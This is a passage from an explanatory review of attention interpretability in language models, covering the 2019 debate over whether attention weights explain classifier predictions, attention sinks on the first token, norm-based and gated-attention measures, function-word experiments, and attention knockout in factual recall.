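
Here θ is a learned vector, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. The score sₜ is positive if hidden state t favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". The weights sum to 1, so the prediction depends only on a weighted average of the scores.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. Seven of their datasets were for yes/no classification of texts, which ranged from film-review sentences averaging 19 tokens to hospital discharge summaries averaging about 2,000. The others were for answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

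They compared the weights with two measures. The gradient estimates how much the prediction would change if the input at one word changed slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the class probabilities change when the word is deleted.

To measure agreement they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words and checks whether both measures put the two in the same order:

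τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For IMDb film reviews, τ between weights and gradients was 0.37. If there are no ties, this means the two measures ranked about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The table gives averages for five of the datasets, with a range where the two classes differed. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

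| Dataset | BiLSTM: weights and gradients | BiLSTM: weights and leave-one-out | Simpler model: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

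The contrast with the simpler model suggests that the recurrent network causes the problem. Jain and Wallace suspect that it mixes information from many words into each hidden state, while the heatmap labels that state with a single word.

Noise alone probably does not explain the low values of τ. A long text contains many irrelevant words, and the order in which two measures rank them is mostly random, but this should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out as well. Those two agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average, with the sentence-pair task as the only exception. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words, and that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth.

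### Different weights, same prediction

In their other test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights, not the hidden states. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. The median change in the prediction was often small, even when one word had received most of the attention.

They then searched, separately for each text, for weights as different as possible from the learned ones that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The measure of difference was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

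JSD(α, α′) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ α′ₜ ln(α′ₜ/mₜ), with mₜ = (αₜ + α′ₜ)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and at most ln 2, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both. For many texts, the search for alternative weights came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the learned weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model still gave the review a firmly negative score of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to present either heatmap as the reason for it.

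The formula for ŷ shows why such alternatives are easy to find. In this invented example, a text has four hidden states, and three sets of weights give the same average score:

| Hidden state | Score | Learned weight | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Weighted average | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

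A heatmap of alternative A would highlight the first word and a heatmap of B the second, with a divergence of 0.68 between them. In general, the weights only have to sum to 1 and keep the average score the same. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, so these two equations leave 177 independent ways to change the weights, as long as none becomes negative.

The diabetes data were a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis. If so, only a few hidden states in the formula would have high scores, and the average could stay high only if those states kept most of the weight.

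### Erasing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the rest of the model, a weaker requirement than identifying the important words in the text. Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes in each task. Some classifiers had one attention layer over all the words. Others had one layer over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences, and for these the test covered only the sentence weights.

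To erase a hidden state, they set its weight to 0 and rescaled the others, as an attention knockout does within one layer. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would have shrunk in a way that never happened during training.

Erasing the state with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. In the recurrent models with sentence weights, erasing the top state flipped the decision in 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. In under 3% of texts, erasing the random state flipped the decision but erasing the top state did not. Neither erasure changed the decision in 84 to 90% of texts, although these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

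A text can contain the same evidence several times, so an explanation may need to include several hidden states. Serrano and Smith therefore erased states one at a time, from the highest attention weight down, until the classifier's decision changed. If a different order changes the decision sooner, the states erased by attention weight aren't the smallest set that the decision depends on.

With the four hidden states above, the contributions (weight times score) are 0.4, 0.3, 1.0 and −0.9. Their sum is positive, so the decision is "yes". Erasing the states in order of weight leaves a sum of 0.4, then 0.1, then −0.9, so the decision flips after three erasures. Erasing state 3 first leaves −0.2, so the decision flips after one. Rescaling the weights changes the size of the sum but not its sign. An order based on gradients would start with state 3, because a small increase in its weight raises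 the sum more than the same increase in any other weight.

Serrano and Smith compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, an order by gradient, and an order by gradient times attention weight. The attention order often flipped the decision sooner than the random order. But in all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of these models, the gradient order was sooner in more than half of all texts.

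Changing the classification also took surprisingly many erasures. In some of the recurrent models with one attention layer over all the words, the typical text kept its original classification until nearly every hidden state had been erased. Repeated evidence in a text would delay the change under any order, so the high number alone doesn't count against attention. The comparison with gradients is stronger evidence because the same repetition affects both orders.

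Decisions flipped much sooner when the recurrent network was replaced so that each hidden state contained information only from a word and its two neighbours on either side. With no mixing between words, they flipped sooner still, and attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients. These more readable models were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent models that also had a single attention layer. Consistent with these results, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention in all its models correlated more strongly with the importance of hidden states than with that of input words.

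### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing but challenged the argument based on alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the computed weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single model would produce all the alternatives. They had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

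The other objection, "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", was that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding a second one doesn't make the first false. This objection is stronger if a heatmap is taken to show only that the highlighted words were enough for the prediction, since several heatmaps can then be right at once. An equally good alternative is a serious problem if the heatmap is taken to show that the prediction came from these words and not others. Jain and Wallace had foreseen the objection and replied that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight them all.

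Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed their own tests, on six of the yes/no datasets. They began by giving every hidden state the same weight, because attention is unlikely to explain the predictions of a model that doesn't benefit from it. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On the two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from the later tests. On the diabetes data, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did contribute something there.

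Next they trained the same model eight times with different random seeds to see how much attention varies when nobody deliberately alters it. On the film-review sentences, the weights hardly changed. On the diabetes data, the weights for patients without diabetes differed widely between seeds, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less remarkable.

This variation can also count against attention as an explanation. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) likewise found very unstable weights on some datasets, including diabetes, and warned that interpreting a model through its attention could therefore be misleading. Two analysts who trained the same model with different seeds might get quite different heatmaps. That is a fault if the two trained models work in the same way, but the attention weights alone can't show whether they do.

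The last test asked whether the weights carry information that another model can use. Wiegreffe and Pinter took a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and forced it to combine the words with weights taken from elsewhere. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help. For comparison, they also trained alternative BiLSTMs, each a single model whose attention differed from the original's over the whole dataset, and used the weights from these. The F1 scores were:

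| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
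| Simple network, weights from the alternative BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the alternative weights on three of the datasets, and on both film-review datasets they were worse than equal weights. So the BiLSTM's learned weights seem to mark words that matter for the task.

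The alternative models also supported part of the original criticism. On each of the four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an alternative that matched the original model's F1 score to within 0.01 while its attention diverged by 0.4 or more on average. The models that supplied weights to the simple network diverged more, by about 0.58 to 0.65, so it isn't clear that the milder alternatives' weights would have done as badly in that network. *The elephant in the interpretability room* adds that developers can produce models whose attention misleads a reader.

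Later work suggests that yes/no classification makes alternative models unusually easy to find. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train them for question answering and for judging sentence pairs. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that altering attention lowered scores far more in tasks with two texts or a generated output than in classifying a single text. Shuffling the learned weights lowered scores by 12 to 30 points in some of the two-text and generation tasks.

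### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the disagreement came from two meanings of "explanation", which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

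People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would have to know already how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though every heatmap was unfaithful.

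Each group's tests of faithfulness depend on an assumption:

- Jain and Wallace assumed that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, it reasons similarly. Two different heatmaps for one decision then count against attention.
- Serrano and Smith assumed that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. Repeated evidence violates this, because removing one copy has little effect while another remains.
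- Wiegreffe and Pinter, when they trained alternative models, relied on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. If the models in fact reached the same answers by different routes, different attention could be faithful to each of them.

The tests with equal weights and with the simple network both score predictions against the correct labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against this in tests of faithfulness, because an explanation should also account for a model's mistakes. A high score in the simple network means that the weights pick out words useful for the task, but the BiLSTM that produced the weights may have relied on other words, or on information about other words stored in the same hidden states.

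These experiments did not measure plausibility, because none of them asked people to judge the heatmaps. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that neither side's results affect research into plausible explanations, but that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious about attention. On the second point, they agree with Jain and Wallace more than the two papers' titles suggest.

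Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to label explanations "faithful" or "not faithful". Any explanation simplifies what the model did, so someone can always find a case where it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. The diabetes results fit this proposal, since attention behaved much more like an explanation for patients the model classified as diabetic than for the rest. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a 2022 review that also found that the answer depends heavily on the task, and adds that neither side has conclusive theoretical support.

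### From classifiers to transformers

In the BiLSTM classifier, a hidden state can affect the prediction only through a single attention weight. In a transformer, information can take many routes through heads, layers and the residual stream, so the search for alternative weights has no exact counterpart.

Alternative attention weights that barely change the output could be easier or harder to find in a language model than in a text classifier. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary rather than one number, so fewer changes to the weights would leave the output nearly the same. But it also has hundreds of heads, and some may compensate for changes in others.

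The finding about mixing applies better to transformers. In the 2019 classifiers, attention was a poorer guide to which words mattered once the recurrent network had spread information across the hidden states. A transformer's earlier layers also spread information between positions, so a weight in a late layer, like a weight on a BiLSTM's hidden state, is labelled with one token but applies to a vector that also carries information from other tokens.

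*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how researchers responded to the dispute by disabling whole heads instead of only looking at their weights. Most of BERT's 144 heads turned out to contribute little. The heads with the highest average weights weren't necessarily the most important, and some heads that gave high weights mainly to neighbouring words were among the least important. Kadem and Zheng conclude that heatmaps can suggest hypotheses, which interventions have to test. Interventions also have a version of the repeated-evidence problem, because if two heads do the same job, disabling either one alone has little effect and both look unimportant.

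*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports an experiment in which raising attention to function words in models that generate text had little overall benefit. It concludes that average attention describes a model's behaviour more than it determines that behaviour.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested attention as an importance score in two current architectures, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks included sentiment classification, yes/no questions and open-ended generation. They kept each word's input vector with a probability equal to its importance score and replaced the other vectors with zeros. A sufficiency score measures how well the model preserves its output when given mostly the words ranked as important, and a comprehensiveness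 score measures how much the output changes when those words are removed.

An earlier version of this procedure could reverse a comparison between methods, because a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, and this alone raises its sufficiency score. On IMDb reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a sufficiency score of 0.132, while attention kept 17 and reached 0.052. Huang and Chan therefore rescale each method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words, and average the results over shares from 5% to 95%.

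With this correction, attention from the last layer did better than random scores on sufficiency but not clearly on comprehensiveness. The averages over five datasets were:

| Importance score | Sufficiency, one model | Sufficiency, other model | Comprehensiveness, one model | Comprehensiveness, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
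| Random | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Gradients had a clear advantage over attention in only one of the four comparisons. That is a smaller gap than in the 2019 experiments, though the measures differ too much to compare directly. Most methods, including the gradient-based ones, beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had ranked the most important words wrongly. Inputs with zeroed vectors also differ from ordinary text. The attention scores came only from the last layer, where information from different words has already mixed.

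## Attention that carries little information: the first token and function words

In attention heatmaps of many language models, the first column is the brightest, even when the first token is only a start marker. Researchers call a position an attention sink if it receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. The 2019 experiments on classifiers showed that an attention weight can be a poor measure of importance. Sinks are a more extreme case, because the largest weight in a row can belong to a position that adds almost nothing to the head's output.

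### A cache without its first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on endless text. A model's cache grows with every token, so an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. Perplexity was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

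The model depended on having some tokens at the start rather than on the book's particular opening words, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. They attribute the collapse without those tokens to the softmax, because dropping the first token increases every other weight, as a knockout does. The damage varied between models. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 when it lost the first four.

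*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern back to several papers from 2019, which called it "null attention" or, in BERT, a "no-op" (an operation that does nothing). One of these, by Brunner and colleagues, also measured how tokens mix in BERT.

### How much weight the first token receives

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count the heads whose average weight on the first position exceeds a threshold ε:

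sink rate = share of all heads with (1/T) Σᵢ Aᵢ₁ > ε

Here T is the number of tokens and Aᵢ₁ is the weight that query position i gives to position 1. Gu and colleagues set ε to 0.3, while Barbero and colleagues used 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models.

| Model | Threshold | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.3 | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.3 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99% |
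| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% |

The threshold probably accounts for most of the gap between the two 8B models. It also makes the numbers easy to misquote. Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the start token, but the 78% in their table is the share of heads that give the start token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. That implies an average over all heads of at least 0.62.

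Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that, in their standard 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received on average 46.7% of the attention across all layers and 83% in layer 21.

The text makes little difference to these figures. Gu and colleagues found a sink in 91% of Llama 3 8B's heads even when the input was a random series of tokens. But when the input was one token repeated throughout, the rate fell to 0% in the Mistral and Llama models. These models encode only the distance between positions, so a repeated token produces the same vector everywhere and nothing distinguishes the first position from the rest. GPT2-XL, which has a separate learned vector for each position, still had a sink in 62% of its heads.

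### Why heads attend to it

Xiao and colleagues start from the fact that a head's attention weights have a fixed sum, so the head must put its attention somewhere even if nothing in the text matches its query. The first position is a convenient place for this attention because every later position can attend to that position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first position also never receives information from another token. So if every prompt begins with the same start token, the vectors at that position are the same for every prompt and cannot contain anything about the user's text.

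The high scores come from the direction of the key. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first position has an unusually long vector in the residual stream but short keys and values, and that its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to a few early MLPs, which write extremely large numbers into a few entries of the vector. Before the next attention step, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size). The large entries dominate the result, so it is nearly constant, and so is the key computed from it. A head whose queries line up with that key gives the position a high score in any prompt.

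Gu and colleagues tested the softmax explanation by training small models, with about 60 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables. In one version, they gave each head an extra slot with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. The sink moved to that slot in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token, and the model predicted text as well as it did without the slot. When they fixed the slot's value at a large vector instead, the sink largely returned to the first token. The sink apparently serves to hold spare attention where it adds almost nothing to a head's output.

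In another version, a sigmoid function replaced the softmax. It turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. The sink rate fell from 18% to 0.4%. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their total, which makes them sum to 1 again, raised the rate to 30%. In models with 1 billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid lowered the rate from 45% to 2.5%, with a slightly worse prediction loss (3.10 instead of 3.07). This is good evidence that the fixed sum is at least part of the cause.

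Attending to a sink can also effectively turn a head off. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds a large vector to the residual stream after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere. A heatmap shows one bright cell per row in both cases.

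Barbero and colleagues argue that switching heads off is useful because it limits mixing. Each attention step blends information from different tokens, and in a deep model with a long prompt the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the layers if they had removed the start token. Part of that difference may come from the unusual input, because removing the start token can damage a model by itself. In a small model trained with the start token always first, removing it cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

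Their other evidence comes from training. Models with 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and more sinks as the sequences got longer, although every model saw the same total amount of text. The rise from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B also fits the argument. But when Gu and colleagues compared five model families at their lower threshold, larger models tended to have more sinks in only one family, Pythia.

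These explanations are compatible. The fixed sum creates spare attention, a position with a small value absorbs it harmlessly, and the model mixes less information as a result. However, models trained without a sink suggest that a sink isn't necessary for this.

### Models built to avoid sinks

Xiao and colleagues proposed adding a learned token to the start of every training text to serve as the sink. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way needed only that one initial token in its cache, while an ordinary model needed several. They also tried adding 1 to the softmax's denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1, but that model still used some of the early tokens as sinks.

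Qiu and colleagues removed most of the sink with a gate, a set of learned multipliers between 0 and 1 applied to each head's output:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the vector at the query position before attention, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A head can now produce almost nothing by closing its gate, whatever its attention weights are. They compared several versions of the 15-billion-parameter model:

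| Version | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last row is the most informative about why sinks exist. Its gate has nearly the same form as the one in the second row but can't close, and the sink stayed almost as strong as in the model without a gate. We would expect this result if heads use the sink mainly to switch themselves off.

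The gated model also did better on texts longer than those it had trained on. The two models scored nearly the same on a test of long-context skills at 32,000 tokens. After both were extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard model 31.7.

Qiu and colleagues also conclude that sinks can exist without very large entries in the residual stream. When they put the gate on the values instead, the average of the largest entries fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

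In an ordinary model, a bright first column in the heatmap suggests that a head is inactive. A gated model's heatmap looks cleaner without that column, but the reader can no longer use it to spot inactive heads. Each row still sums to 1 when the gate is almost closed, so a weight of 0.50 on "un" may belong to a head that passes on a tenth of its output. Readers therefore need the gate values as well as the weights to tell how much a head contributes.

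### Multiplying weight by value size

A norm-based measure accounts for small values by multiplying each weight by the length, or norm, of the vector it applies to. Qiu and colleagues write a head's output as a sum with one term per key position, in which the weight multiplies the value after the output matrix has transformed it. The length of each term is

cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · ‖vⱼW_O‖

where vⱼ is the value vector at key position j, W_O is the head's part of the output matrix and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The following table uses the "unhappiness" weights with invented lengths:

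| Key position | Weight | Value size | Contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 5% |
| "un" | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 | 79% |
| "h" | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 12% |
| "appiness" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 4% |

The start token has three times the weight of "un" but contributes about a seventeenth as much. Only "appiness" contributes less, and only slightly.

The measure corrects for small values, but it uses only the length of each token's contribution and ignores its direction. If "un" added 1.00 to some entry of the residual stream and another token subtracted 1.00 from the same entry, both would look important even though they cancel out. Value vectors may also share a component. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the head adds that component in full however it distributes its attention, but the measure still includes a share of it in every position's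 score.

A large contribution also may not affect the answer. Later layers may not use it, or they may respond strongly to a small contribution in a direction they are sensitive to. Token labels are unreliable in late layers, which is a problem for this measure too.

Removing a position can also harm the model's predictions even if that position contributes little. Blocking the start token would still increase the other attention weights, which is how Xiao and colleagues explain the perplexity of 5,158.

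### Function words

Articles, prepositions and punctuation marks may also receive attention for reasons other than their meaning. One hypothesis is that they act as relay tokens for nearby words. Dangal and Shakya tested this on small models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, but the attention sink interfered with their first measurement.

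They measured how quickly attention falls with distance, using random positions in texts of up to 512 tokens and averaging the weight given to the token at each distance back over all heads and layers. In GPT-2 the average fell from 0.018 at a distance of 5 to 0.0015 at a distance of 80, but jumped to 0.0156 at exactly 100. At that same distance, it rose to almost four times its value at distance 5 in LLaMA-1B (the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2) and to about two and a half times in OPT-1.3B.

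The jump at exactly 100 tokens came from how Dangal and Shakya sampled positions, not from anything in the language. The token at that distance was the first in the sequence, so the average included the attention sink. They left this distance out of their analysis. The error was easy to notice because it affected only one point on a smooth curve. If the average had included the first position at every distance, the whole curve would have been too high and might have looked normal.

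Dangal and Shakya tested whether function words matter by replacing prepositions before a target word with line breaks, then doing the same to an equal number of random content words. Replacing the prepositions did more damage at 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, 7 of 20 in GPT-2, and none in LLaMA-1B. They acknowledge that line breaks are not a neutral substitute. Gu and colleagues cite work in which full stops and line breaks became attention sinks, so the replacement may have shifted attention as well as removing a word.

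They then raised the attention to function words directly. They added a number δ to the score of every function word before the softmax, in the same place where a knockout adds −∞, in all heads and layers. With δ = 2, the average weight at a distance of 5 rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-1B. The effects on the models' behaviour were:

| Model | Runs with different seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
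| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-1B | 2 | no significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | better by 1.6 points on average at distances 10–30, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3B | 2 | worse, by up to 5 points |

Dangal and Shakya think the gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancel out. They conclude that function words contribute through the information stored in their vectors, and that giving them more attention doesn't improve that information. Adding new function words did help. A comma inserted at a likely clause boundary harmed GPT-2's predictions less than a random content word inserted elsewhere. This may be because a new token can collect information of its own, though the difference in position may explain part of the result.

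The rise in attention is surprisingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies an exponentiated score by about 7.4, so function words would already need to hold about 80% of a single row's weight for the rise after rescaling to be only 16 to 24%. The averages may instead include other tokens, since their starting values, 0.0113 in OPT-1.3B and 0.0112 in LLaMA-1B, are almost the same as the averages for all tokens at that distance. If so, the function words gained more than 16 to 24%.

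Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, the sink could have absorbed the bias, so they may have found no benefit there only because little attention moved. They also applied the same bias to every head, which could have hidden a benefit in the few heads that use function words. They ran two seeds for each LLaMA model, so the harm in LLaMA-3B could be due to chance. They tested only base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, with at most 3.2 billion parameters.

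Their last argument is weaker than they present it. They tested whether models could recall a name from one of four similar sentences. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials, LLaMA-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. They take this as evidence that the rate at which attention falls doesn't predict recall. But attention fell least in OPT-1.3B and most in GPT-2, so recall was better in the models where attention fell less. Within OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-1B, recall improved with distance while attention fell, which supports their view, although the spacing between the sentences also changed.

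### Reading the first column of a heatmap

A large weight on a start token is better read as a rough sign of how inactive the head is at that query position than as evidence that the model used the token's content. The sizes of the value vectors can confirm this. If the prompt has no start token, the first column belongs to a real word, so in "Paris is the capital of", "Paris" may be both the sink and the subject of the sentence. Putting a start token (if the model normally accepts one) or neutral text before it helps separate the two roles. Weight that moves to the new first token was probably sink attention.

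Many people instead delete the first column and rescale each row to sum to 1, which makes the remaining pattern easier to see. This can make an inactive head look like an active one:

| | Start token | "un" | "h" | "appiness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, original weights | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Head B, original weights | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Either head, rescaled | – | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

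If the value vectors are the same size in both heads, head B takes a tenth as much from the word as head A, yet their rescaled plots are identical. Averaging rescaled patterns over many heads makes the distortion worse, because inactive heads then count as much as active ones. The rescaled weights are also the ones the head would have had if the first token had been blocked, but it was not blocked in the run that produced the answer.

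Deleting one column may not remove every sink. Xiao and colleagues had to keep four initial tokens to fully restore Llama 2's performance, and full stops or line breaks later in the prompt can also attract attention in this way. *BOS Summary* (2026) reports that sinks in vision-language models also form on image patches with little content, and cites an analysis arguing that sinks in these models hold global information that affects the output. A patch that can attend to other positions could hold such information, unlike a fixed start token under a causal mask, so its column shouldn't be deleted without a test.

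It is safer to leave the weights unscaled, print the first token's share beside each row, and limit the colour scale to the range of the other columns. Head B then appears almost blank, with 0.96 next to it.

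## How a fact reaches the end of a prompt

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in 2023 to study how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". The model has to supply the answer, "Apple", from what it learned in training, because the prompt doesn't contain it. It must combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation, "is owned by". It predicts the answer at the last position, which can get information from other positions only through attention.

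The experiments used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Both are old and small by current standards. Each model was tested only on the statements it completed correctly from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. This left 1,209 statements for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

### Blocking the last position

In each run, Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to one part of the prompt: the subject, the other words, or the last position itself. If every word were a single token, the subject positions in the example would be "Beats" and "Music", the other words would be "is" and "owned", and the last position would be "by". Stopping "by" from attending to itself doesn't remove its vector from the residual stream.

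They measured the relative change in the probability of the answer:

Δ = (p_knockout − p_base) / p_base

If "Apple" has a probability of 0.50 in the normal run and 0.20 with the knockout, the change is −60%, though "Apple" may still be the top answer.

The design tests only direct reads by the last position, and relay tokens can still pass on information about the subject.

### Why the block covers several layers

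The knockout covered a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, or a little under a fifth of each model. Geva and colleagues moved this window through the network and plotted the loss at each step. They blocked several layers at once because if they had blocked only layer 20, for example, information about the subject may already have reached the last position in layer 19.

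The width of the window affects what the curve can show. Suppose that layers 20 and 24 can each bring the answer to the last position, and that either one is enough. The model then loses the answer only when the window covers both:

| Layers in the window | Middle layer of the windows that remove the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 5 | 22 |
| 9 | 20 to 24 |
| 21 | 14 to 30 |

A single-layer window doesn't detect the transfer at all, and a very wide one makes it appear to involve layers that had no part in it. With a nine-layer window, a loss plotted at layer 30 shows only that something in layers 26 to 34 mattered.

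Geva and colleagues tried window widths from 1 to 21 layers and found much the same pattern, except in GPT-2 XL with a single-layer window, where blocking the words other than the subject made no noticeable difference. The model may use information from those words at several layers, so that no single layer is essential.

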